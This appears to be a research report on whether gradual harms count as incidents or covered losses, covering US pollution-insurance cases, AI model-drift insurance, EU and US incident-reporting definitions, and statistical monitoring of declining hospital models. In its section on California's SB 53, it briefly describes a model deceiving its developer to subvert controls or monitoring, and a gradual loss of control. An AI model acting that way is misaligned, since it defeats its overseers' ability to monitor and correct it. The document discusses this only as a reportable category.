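Suppose a worker inhales asbestos from 1955 through 1964, and a doctor diagnoses asbestosis at the end of 1984. Insurer A covered the employer through 1959, insurer B from 1960 through 1974, and insurer C after that. The employer owes the worker $600,000. If a court divides the bill in proportion to the relevant years each insurer covered, the three rules give very different results.

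| Trigger | Relevant years | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1955–1964 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Manifestation | 1984 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Continuous | 1955–1984 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

(Not every court divides the bill. In Keene, the court let the policyholder collect from whichever insurer it chose, up to the policy limit, and left that insurer to recover money from the others.)

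The manifestation rule is the simplest because a diagnosis has a date. But it lets insurers stop offering cover once the first cases appear, which would leave the employer uninsured for workers who are already injured but don't know it yet. The continuous rule avoids this problem and probably fits the medical facts best, but it involves every insurer that covered the employer over thirty years. None of the rules requires anyone to determine when healthy lungs became diseased.

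Rhode Island's courts add another possible date, when a reasonably diligent policyholder could have discovered the damage. The state's Supreme Court revived a claim by the manufacturer Textron over chemicals that had gradually seeped from a waste pond into the groundwater. An advantage of this rule over one based on actual awareness is that a company cannot postpone the date by not looking for damage.

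### Does "sudden" mean quick or unexpected?

After agreeing to cover slow harm, insurers soon limited that coverage. From the early 1970s, the standard liability policy excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". Whether insurers owed billions of dollars in clean-up costs came to depend on the meaning of "sudden".

The Supreme Court of Georgia sided with the landowner in *Claussen v. Aetna Cas. & C. Co.* (1989). Henry Claussen owned 52 acres that the city of Jacksonville, Florida, used as a landfill from 1968. From 1971 the city dumped almost only industrial and chemical waste there, and it returned the site in 1977. Claussen said he did not know the waste was hazardous. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency found contaminated groundwater and told him and others to deal with it. The site ranked 26th on a national list of the worst hazardous waste sites.

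His insurer, Aetna, argued that several years of dumping could not be sudden. The court found that dictionaries gave "unexpected" as a primary meaning of "sudden", and that people use the word this way in ordinary speech. A sudden turn in the road, for example, is one the driver did not foresee, not one that formed quickly. The word therefore had more than one reasonable meaning, and under Georgia law courts read an ambiguous insurance contract in favour of the policyholder.

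Aetna reasonably replied that the policy already covered only damage that the policyholder neither expected nor intended, so reading "sudden" as "unexpected" seemed to make the exception redundant. The court answered that the general definition required the damage to be unexpected, while the pollution clause required the discharge to be unexpected. A factory that deliberately pours waste into a pit, wrongly believing it harmless, would meet the first requirement but not the second. The judges also had evidence that, when insurers introduced the exclusion, an industry body told the state's insurance commissioner that the change would make no difference to the vast majority of policyholders. Three justices dissented, arguing that "sudden" clearly includes abruptness in this context.

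Two years later, the Michigan Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Upjohn Co. v. New Hampshire Ins. Co.* (1991). In August 1982 a drug factory in Puerto Rico began pumping toxic by-products into an underground tank. An employee measured the level every weekday. It held steady at 475 gallons until 16 August, when the factory added about 1,700 gallons and the reading fell to 80. Over the next two and a half weeks the factory pumped in eight more batches of the same size, although the readings still did not match the amounts added. The company stopped only after the monthly audit on 3 September. About 15,000 gallons had leaked through three holes that corrosion had made in the tank.

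The lower courts had ruled for Upjohn because even a continuous discharge can be unexpected. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed, holding that "accidental" already means unexpected and unintended, while "sudden" combines the unexpected with "a temporal element". The main advantage of Michigan's reading is that it gives each adjective a distinct meaning. But Upjohn would have had difficulty winning even in Georgia, since anyone who compared the first day's reading with the amount pumped in could have expected the rest of the leak.

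Michigan LCV, an environmental group, points out that businesses have more reason to prevent leaks if they can't insure against them, but that less money is then available for cleaning up and compensating victims. Aetna had made a similar argument about incentives in Georgia, saying that cover for slow pollution would encourage landowners to ignore it. The Georgia judges found this somewhat persuasive but thought that newer environmental laws had made it largely out of date.

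The Georgia court said that most courts at the time favoured "unexpected". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later described them as "divided nearly evenly". Even judges who require speed have to decide what must happen quickly. Environmental Law Reporter's *Grant-Southern Iron & Metal Co. v. CNA Ins. Co.* (1990) summarises a decision under Michigan law that distinguished continuous pollution from separate, isolated discharges spread over a long period, so a company with twenty small spills could have a stronger claim to coverage than one with a single steady leak.

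Insurers eventually stopped relying on the word "sudden". The standard US form dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception in 1986, leaving a much broader pollution exclusion. British insurers kept an exception but rewrote it in terms that leave little room for argument over definitions. According to the Law Gazette, their 1991 wording covers pollution only from an unexpected incident that "takes place in its entirety at a specific time and place".

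### Insurance for models that get worse

Liability insurers are deciding how to treat artificial intelligence. Until recently, most policies did not mention it, so they covered many AI losses by default, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that one mistake by a miscalibrated system can lead to thousands of identical claims, and they have little past data for setting prices.

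Some insurers have responded by excluding AI altogether. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), an optional addition to policies for products and completed work, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a trained, machine-based system that can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, and a diagnostic model arguably does too, since its reading of a scan could count as a response. If generative AI is in the chain of causes, the exclusion applies regardless of how quickly the harm develops, whether a wrong dose kills a patient in an hour or a patient declines over three years.

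Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. But filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a vice president at ISO's parent company who helped write the clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

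Other insurers sell cover for the kind of slow decline that a homeowners' policy leaves out. In April 2025 Chaucer (2025), an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, announced a liability policy with the Toronto firm Armilla that covers, among other things, "model drift (performance degradation over time)". According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, the policy covers legal fees and damages if a customer or another third party sues over harm the system caused. A single mistake is not enough for a payout, because the insurer must judge that the system performed below initial expectations, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

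The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a related product, aiSure, since 2018. It describes the trigger as "unexpected errors in the ongoing performance of AI models". The cover usually backs a guarantee that an AI company gives its customers. A version launched with the insurer Mosaic in February 2026 provides up to €15 million of cover and pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette.

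With a fixed target, nobody has to establish when the decline began or how fast it went. But errors can increase substantially while performance stays above the target. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year, starts at 95% accuracy, and has a guaranteed minimum of 90%. If its accuracy slips to 91%, its errors rise from 50,000 a year to 90,000 without breaching the guarantee. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. In one of Munich Re's examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the policy pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. A model can become much less accurate than it was at the start and still meet that standard.

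Insurers cover the decay of an AI model even though they call the decay of a roof uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates model drift as meeting all six of its criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses are random and that their probability can be estimated. The paper relies on public descriptions of the products rather than signed contracts, so it may overstate what insurers would pay. Treating the two differently makes sense if nobody knows whether a given model will fall below its target during the policy. Armilla says it assesses a model's probability of degradation before insuring it, and Chaucer told the Financial Times that it would refuse systems too prone to breakdown. If a model reliably lost half a point of accuracy every month, its decline would be as predictable as a roof's, and an insurer would have little reason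 to cover it.

Of the three medical cases, this cover best fits the hospital whose model gets slightly worse every month, provided that someone measures the decline and it crosses the agreed threshold. It is less clear whether the cover would apply to the morning when the tool fails. Mosaic's policy covers missed accuracy targets rather than technology outages, so it might pay if the tool starts giving wrong answers but not if it stops working. A performance guarantee would not cover the case of the doctors who find less disease without their tool, because the model is performing as promised.

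## Do current AI incident definitions require a sudden event?

Of the main definitions, only the AIAAIC Repository's contains the word "sudden". The repository is a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and nobody is legally required to report to it. The AI laws compared here don't use the word, but other parts of their wording can exclude slow harm just as effectively.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition of an AI incident that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes for international use. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how the database's editors apply its definition. The database is an archive that relies on press reports and other public documents. Sidhu and colleagues quote the AIAAIC definition and several of the legal ones.

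| Definition | What has to happen | Does harm have to occur? |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC, incident | "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public | No, potential harm is enough |
| OECD, AI incident | "an event, circumstance or series of events" | Yes |
| AI Incident Database, incident | "an alleged harm or near harm event" | No, near harm is enough |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Yes |
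| California and New York, critical safety incident | One of four listed happenings | In three of the four |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, incident | "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" | No |

### Events, circumstances and trends

Even AIAAIC's wording might not exclude slow harm, because courts have disagreed about what "sudden" means. The Georgia judges in the Claussen landfill case read it as "unexpected", while the Michigan judges in Upjohn also required the event to happen quickly. A diagnostic model's unexpected decline over two years would therefore be sudden under the Georgia reading but not the Michigan one. Much less money depends on the answer for AI incidents than in those cases, since harm that doesn't meet the definition is usually just left off a public list.

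The OECD's definition covers slow harm most readily, mainly because it includes the word "circumstance", which can describe a gradual condition such as a corroded pipe. Perset and Aranda explain that the wording is meant to allow for smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one, and they add that the harm from a serious incident can be prolonged. They don't explain how to add up the smaller incidents, or over what period. The definition also covers harm from a system's "use", even if the system doesn't malfunction.

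Shorter versions of the definition also tend to omit the word "circumstance." In their own summary, Perset and Aranda describe an incident as an "event" that results in actual harm. The European Commission repeats this shorter version in the main text of its draft guidance on Article 73 and puts the full definition in a footnote.

The AI Incident Database's editors apply its broad one-line definition narrowly. Atherton and McGregor require a "specific event or traceable episode", and the editor should be able to identify what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. A general trend is not enough. They presume that degraded performance is outside the database unless there is evidence of meaningful downstream effects. They presume the same of aggregate claims that cannot be broken down into identifiable events or a bounded episode.

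Some of this material can still go into the database as an "issue", its term for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Suppose researchers find that a diagnostic model used in forty hospitals misses 5% more tumours than it once did, but they can't identify any patient whose tumour it missed. Under the guide's rules, the study would be an issue. If a newspaper then identified one such patient, that would be an incident. This rule makes sense for an archive that has to keep its entries distinct, and the editors can make exceptions. It would be a perverse rule for regulators, because the study of forty hospitals is better evidence than the single case.

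### What counts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident". The four harms that make one serious are:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In September 2025 the European Commission tried to fill the gap with draft guidance that describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in the characteristics of performance. Under the guidance, a system malfunctions if it doesn't work as intended or fails to maintain the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "significant drops in accuracy".

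None of this has to happen quickly, and a drop in accuracy is close to what happens in the hospital whose model gets slightly worse every month. But the Commission doesn't define "significant" or say over what period to measure the drop. A model can make many more errors than it used to and still perform as documented, like the insured chatbot that stayed above its guaranteed minimum. The draft therefore supports both a provider who argues that nothing has malfunctioned and a regulator who points to a significant drop.

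The Commission also excludes harm that results from unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could argue that this covers mistakes by doctors who have lost skill through relying on its tool, since the doctors make the final error. But such mistakes may not be unexpected, particularly if the provider knows that people come to depend on the tool.

The Commission also reads the fundamental-rights category narrowly, because it worries that authorities will receive reports that need no action. It says providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Nobody can tell from a single case that such errors are frequent, so this category depends on adding up harms over time. In the health category, by contrast,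 a single death is enough to require a report.

As far as the public record shows, the guidance is still a draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not published a final version when the Act was amended in July 2026. The draft also has gaps. The paragraph meant to illustrate the rule for medical devices, for instance, contains only "For example" followed by dots in brackets where the example should be.

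The December 2027 date for the main high-risk obligations applies to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education. Cuatrecasas gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Neither date covers Article 73, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the article, still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. If that date is correct, the reporting duty already formally applies, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

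### Deterioration in medical devices

The first hospital's model would normally count as a medical device in the EU, so injuries would be reported under the older Medical Device Regulation, using that regulation's definition. For AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

That regulation defines an incident as "any malfunction or deterioration" in a device's characteristics or performance. US tax courts, by contrast, exclude "progressive deterioration". Including deterioration makes sense for medical devices because hip implants and pacemaker batteries wear out inside people. The definition also covers undesirable side effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. The Commission's draft for the AI Act covers user errors less broadly.

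Deterioration alone doesn't create a duty to report. The manufacturer has to report a *serious* incident, which the regulation defines as one that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The words "might lead" matter a great deal for a model in decline, because the manufacturer can't simply wait until a patient is hurt. (The regulation also has a separate duty to report rising trends.)

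A model that reads scans falls under a definition written with slow decline in mind, while a model that ranks job applicants or emergency calls falls under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which was not. The Act's definition leaves out the word "deterioration", although the earlier definition was available when the Act was drafted and the Commission quotes it in a footnote to the draft guidance.

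### General-purpose models

The dispute over the Hugging Face attack concerned Article 55 of the EU AI Act. This article requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The 2026 amendments did not delay the reporting duties for these models, according to the National Law Review.

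The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and a general-purpose model is a component that many products share. For models, the European Commission therefore points providers to Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code keeps Article 73's time limits for the corresponding harms and adds a limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Its reports also include the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations if these are unclear. This is a small but useful allowance for slow harm, because a provider can't refuse to complete the form on the grounds that the start date is unknown.

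### Could a gradual process be a "critical safety incident"?

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, roughly the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power. It almost certainly would not cover a hospital's specialised diagnostic model. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, some of which could happen slowly.

- **Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury.** (The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.) A thief could copy the weights a little at a time for months, so the theft could be gradual. Ordinary drift wouldn't count, because no intruder has changed anything.
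- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The law ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. If slightly worse medical advice killed a thousand people over five years, this limb would not cover it.
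- **Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.** This could have a gradual cause. A company might hand over a few more decisions every month until its staff can no longer intervene effectively, without anyone noticing the day on which they lost control.
- **Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.** The developer might discover this only from a pattern of small deceptions. It is also the only limb that doesn't require any harm to have happened.

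Gradual theft, gradual loss of control and a long-running deception could all be reportable in California. A gradual loss of accuracy could not be, at least on its own, and neither could a loss of skill among users. The law leaves out these two slow harms because it covers catastrophes and attacks on the developer's control, not because it requires harm to be sudden.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final form of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to critical harm, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Their comparison doesn't include the Illinois law.

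### Incidents without a start or an end

The AI Incident Database's editors have the most practical experience of these questions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the database, which then held more than 750 incidents, for cases that were difficult to handle with their editing method.

For some incidents, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the editors couldn't establish when the harm started or when it could be said to have ended. Other incidents were still going on. Russian disinformation campaigns, for example, consist of many separate fakes that change over time and cross borders, and journalists often describe them as one long operation. The editors gave a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry because it had enough coverage. For other campaigns, they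 could only record the whole operation.

A long incident also makes the cause harder to find. Developers release new versions and add safeguards while the harm continues, so there may be several systems to investigate.

The editors also struggled with harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that it may be unobservable in any one of them. For example, they had recorded a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to users who were already most sceptical about the election. It was unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, although society arguably was. Paeth and colleagues chose to include such cases but thought they were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

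The paper shows that these problems exist but doesn't count how many of the 750 incidents had them. A count might not have helped much, because a database built largely from news reports will tend to miss harms that never produced a newsworthy event.

Atherton and McGregor have since set conventions that settle some of this. Editors date an ongoing episode from when harm first occurred, for example the date of the earliest documented discriminatory decision. They can give a campaign and an event within it separate entries if both are useful. Aggregate studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases now count as issues rather than incidents, and the YouTube entry might not qualify as an incident if someone submitted it today.

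Conventions like these don't settle what a law should require. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues said it was still an open problem how to count harm from one model when the harm is spread across many people or separate deployments. They also asked where a near miss ends and an incident begins, whether definitions should be standardised, and how to test whether a new definition works as intended. None of the regulations they compared defines the general term "incident".

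### Losing slow harm without the word "sudden"

A threshold of seriousness can exclude slow harm if people apply it to each incident separately. For property, the European Commission's threshold is damage that impairs the property's use and, in any case, exceeds 5% of its purchase price. If a faulty control system causes damage equal to 3% of a machine's purchase price every year, the damage passes 5% in the second year only if both years count as one incident. The Commission's approach to environmental harm handles slow damage better because it refers to existing environmental law, which considers how long the damage lasts and the baseline condition of the affected area. Comparing the area with its baseline can reveal slow damage, but the health category has no equivalent comparison.

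The AI Act sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which can be a breach of EU law that harms collective interests, such as public health, in at least two member states besides the one where it originated. However, the Commission considers that the infringement must also be a serious incident in its own right, so a large number of small harms doesn't become reportable just because it is spread over several countries.

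The requirement that harm has already happened is probably a bigger obstacle than any requirement that it be sudden. Under the OECD's definitions, a model that is getting worse but hasn't hurt anyone is a hazard, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report hazards. This matters less when a system fails suddenly, because harm may follow the hazard within seconds, too soon for a report to help. During a slow decline, there can be a long period before anyone is hurt, which is when a warning would help most.

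Causation is even harder to establish when a system gets worse gradually. Under the Commission's draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. For example, suppose a system that ranks emergency calls, which is on the Act's high-risk list, ranked 10 of every 100 urgent calls too low when the ambulance service bought it and now ranks 15 too low. A caller dies after being ranked too low. If the 10 original errors would have happened anyway, the chance that the decline caused this caller's low ranking is 5 in 15, or one in three. That may meet Article 73's "reasonable likelihood" standard, but it is not more probable than not. The chance exceeds one half only when the system ranks more than 20 urgent calls in 100 too low, over twice its original error rate. Until then, the decline could contribute to dozens of deaths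 across a country without being the probable cause of any particular one.

Misclassification is also on the Commission's list, which offers a way around this. If the incident is the wrong ranking of this one call, causation is much easier to show, and whether the system used to be better doesn't matter. But then the provider has to report deaths from the original 10 errors as well as the additional 5. Each report would describe one bad ranking, and the authority would learn that the system was declining only if somebody counted the reports and knew how many calls there had been.

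These doubts about causation also affect the reporting deadline. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the time limits as starting only once the provider knows about the incident and sees a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that is unsure whether its system has declined can therefore spend months investigating before the 15 days begin. Under the draft guidance, organisations that use these systems should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. The provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. An ambulance service that suspects its call-ranking system is getting worse could use both rules to raise the alarm early, but it would first have to identify a serious incident, and it may have only slightly worse monthly figures.

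## Is the slow decline of a deployed model a reportable incident?

A month of slightly worse results can mean that a model is declining, or only that the hospital was unlucky. Statistics can help tell the two apart, and so can knowing what might have made the model worse.

### How a deployed model gets worse

A diagnostic model learns to predict an outcome, y (such as whether a patient has a tumour), from inputs, x (such as a scan and the patient's age). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the input. Both can change after release while the model stays the same.

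When P(x) changes, the model receives a different mix of patients. Suppose it detects 95% of tumours in patients under 70 but only 75% in older patients. If a quarter of the patients with tumours are in the older group, it detects 90% of tumours overall. If that share rises to half, it detects 85%, even though its detection rate within each age group hasn't changed. An ageing population changes the mix gradually, but a new scanner can change every image overnight. Data can also go missing. If nurses start recording blood pressure later in the shift, a model that runs in the morning won't have that reading.

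A change in P(y|x), often called concept drift, means that the same input now predicts a different outcome. For example, a new treatment may save patients whose test results used to predict death. Treatment guidelines come out on a particular day, but doctors adopt them over months or years, so this kind of decline is often gradual.

A model's outputs can also alter later data. If a sepsis model raises an alarm and doctors give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital's records will show a false alarm. A model retrained on those records may learn to rate such patients as low risk. The records become distorted gradually, but the model's behavior changes in a single step when the hospital starts using the retrained version.

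Finally, the supplier may change the model. The change is sudden, but a hospital that doesn't know about the update may notice only slightly worse results. *From model failure to system harm* points out that records of software versions and of problems after sale are incompletely linked, which can make it difficult to trace the harm back to the update.

Sudden changes can look gradual when people average them. If twelve hospitals each install a new scanner, one hospital a month, and accuracy at each hospital falls in a single day, their average accuracy will still decline gradually over the year. A six-month rolling average similarly turns a one-day drop into a six-month decline. Someone applying the suddenness test to these figures would wrongly classify the harm at every hospital as progressive.

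### Thirty missed cases and no alarming month

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients a month, of whom 20 are ill. At first its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, is 90%, so it misses two a month on average. Sensitivity then falls by half a percentage point every month, causing 0.1 extra misses in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and 2.4 in the twenty-fourth. Over two years, the extra misses add up to 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 30.

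The decline is hard to see in any single month because the number of missed patients also varies by chance. With 20 ill patients a month and a 10% chance of missing each, the standard deviation, which measures this variation, is √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.3 patients. Even in the last month, the 2.4 extra misses are less than two standard deviations above normal.

Suppose the hospital investigates any month with five or more misses. A stable model would cause about one false alarm in two years. In month 24, the declining model would still be more likely than not to have fewer than five misses. Over the whole period it would probably cause five or six alarms, but each one would look like a false alarm from a stable model.

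Adding up the misses works better. If the model had stayed at 90%, the two-year total would have been about 48, with a standard deviation of √24 × 1.3, or about 6.6. The actual total is about 78, more than four standard deviations above that.

| Month | Sensitivity | Extra misses that month | In standard deviations | Extra misses so far | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
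| 12 | 84% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 81% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 78% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 30.0 | 4.6 |

The cumulative test works because random monthly variation partly cancels out, while the extra misses add up. Doubling the period multiplies the noise by only 1.4 but roughly quadruples the extra misses, since the later months are worse.

The test requires the hospital to keep comparing its results with the original 90%, rather than with a baseline it updates every month, and to find out which patients were ill. The hospital may not learn that the model wrongly cleared a patient until the patient returns with symptoms, and it may never learn if the patient goes elsewhere. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies this scarcity of confirmed outcomes as a main obstacle to monitoring medical models.

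### Declines in real hospitals

Some declines in working hospitals closely resemble the example. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time, and all four gradually got worse.

The study tracked AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are the right size. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated.

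| What the model predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before use | Slope after month 6 | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

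Calibration generally worsened first. During the ward model's first six months in use, its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have had little reason to worry, even though a model that alerts staff above a fixed risk threshold could have been flagging the wrong number of patients.

Missing and late data tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients' demographics did. This is useful because a hospital can detect missing data as soon as the model runs, without waiting eight weeks for a diagnosis. This association doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline, and four anonymous models from one organisation can't show how common such declines are. Kopanitsa also reconstructed the figures from past records, so the study gives no date on which staff noticed anything.

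In a larger American case, the decline looks gradual when viewed over several years. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate who will die or go into hospital within 90 days. They analysed 27.8 million yearly scores from 7.2 million veterans. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The score wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people in 2020 than it would have at the 2016 rate.

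That is an average loss of one percentage point a year, but it was uneven. The scores did not drift significantly from 2016 to 2018. The share then fell by 2.7 points in one year and 1.4 in the next, around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

It is also debatable whether the model got worse. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and a score that always flags the top tenth will raise more false alarms when fewer people have those outcomes. On the study's figures, this alone would have cut the 18.3% to about 14.4%, nearly the whole decline. The score still flagged about 48% of the veterans who went on to die or enter hospital, much as it had in 2016, and overall accuracy and AUROC were stable too. But a nurse who telephoned everyone on the list would have made more unnecessary calls, and Kolla and colleagues found that predictions had become unreliable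 for the patients at highest risk.

The study appeared in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes it measured, though staff may have noticed the problem earlier. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model whose failure was easier to notice. Early in the pandemic, its alerts rose by 43%, and it went out of use for a time. Doctors would almost certainly notice such an increase, but they get no alert when a model misses a patient.

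### When does the decline become an incident?

The clearest answer for a hospital model in the EU comes from the Medical Device Regulation, whose definition of an incident includes deterioration. Read literally, this definition covers the first half-point of lost sensitivity in the screening example, but the manufacturer has to report the decline only once it could lead to serious harm.

The AI Act is harder to apply to a system like the one that ranks emergency calls. If a malfunction means performing below the documented level, as in the European Commission's draft guidance, the date of the malfunction depends on the level the provider documented. Suppose the call-ranking system handles 20 urgent calls a month, initially recognises them with 90% sensitivity, and declines as the screening model does.

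| Sensitivity stated in the documentation | First month below it | Extra misses before that month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| At least 85% | 11 | 5.5 |
| At least 80% | 21 | 21 |

With the strictest promise, the malfunction begins before anyone could detect it. With the loosest, the system doesn't count as malfunctioning until the ambulance service has mishandled 21 more urgent calls than it should have. A provider can therefore delay the point at which a decline counts as a malfunction by promising less, much as a low guaranteed minimum makes a payout under performance insurance less likely. Buyers will presumably push for higher promises.

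The choice of measure matters as much as the number. Kopanitsa's ward model would have met a promised AUROC for months while missing a promised level of calibration. An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. A sensitivity of 78% could mean that the model has become a little worse for everyone, or that it now catches only 30% of cases in a group that makes up a fifth of ill patients and still catches 90% in the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a statistical test for finding such groups. It recommends that experts in the field first decide how large a group and how large a decline matter, and the law would have to specify both as well.

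Someone also has to decide whether to count the decline or the misses. The screening example has about 78 misses in two years. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that the doctor overlooks a condition they would otherwise have found. On that approach, each of the 78 misses could be a separate incident if serious harm followed, although about 48 would have happened without any decline. Counting the decline as one incident gives the regulator a single report with the sensitivity for each month. This seems much more useful as an early warning, though a patient who wants to know what happened in their own case still needs the individual record.

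It is also unclear when the provider becomes "aware". In the example, the running total reaches three standard deviations in month 18 on average, or month 20 if diagnoses take eight weeks to arrive. A sudden rise in missing data might give a warning much earlier, but it would show only that the model is working with less information, so the provider could fairly say that it does not know of any harm.

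A provider that reviews each month separately may never notice the decline, and a reporting duty that starts with actual awareness gives it a reason not to look at the months together. A rule like Rhode Island's for hidden pollution would remove that incentive, but someone would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable for a provider when the hospital holds the diagnoses.

### What the FDA is doing about performance in use

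The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has spent much of the past two years asking how to monitor AI after approval. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) explains that makers mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which provide a baseline but aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing hospital. The agency asked what should trigger a closer assessment, how people define and respond to degradation, and what period they look at. The European draft leaves much the same questions open. The request closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stated that it was not proposing any change of policy.

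In August 2026 the FDA followed it with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is also non-binding. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the ideas include periodically repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for drift. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, and how a device maker should detect changes to a model that another company supplies.

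Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in the existing quality rules. A design change after release triggers a new check that the device meets its specifications, but a model's performance can drift without any particular modification. Although the rule has no suddenness test, a drifting model may never undergo the design change that triggers the check. Lenz also doubts that the agency will readily trade checks before approval for monitoring afterwards, since it has been reluctant to do so in the past.

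The paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*), but it may take a while to affect patients. MedTech Dive found that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices more generally, the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing them throughout their working lives (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

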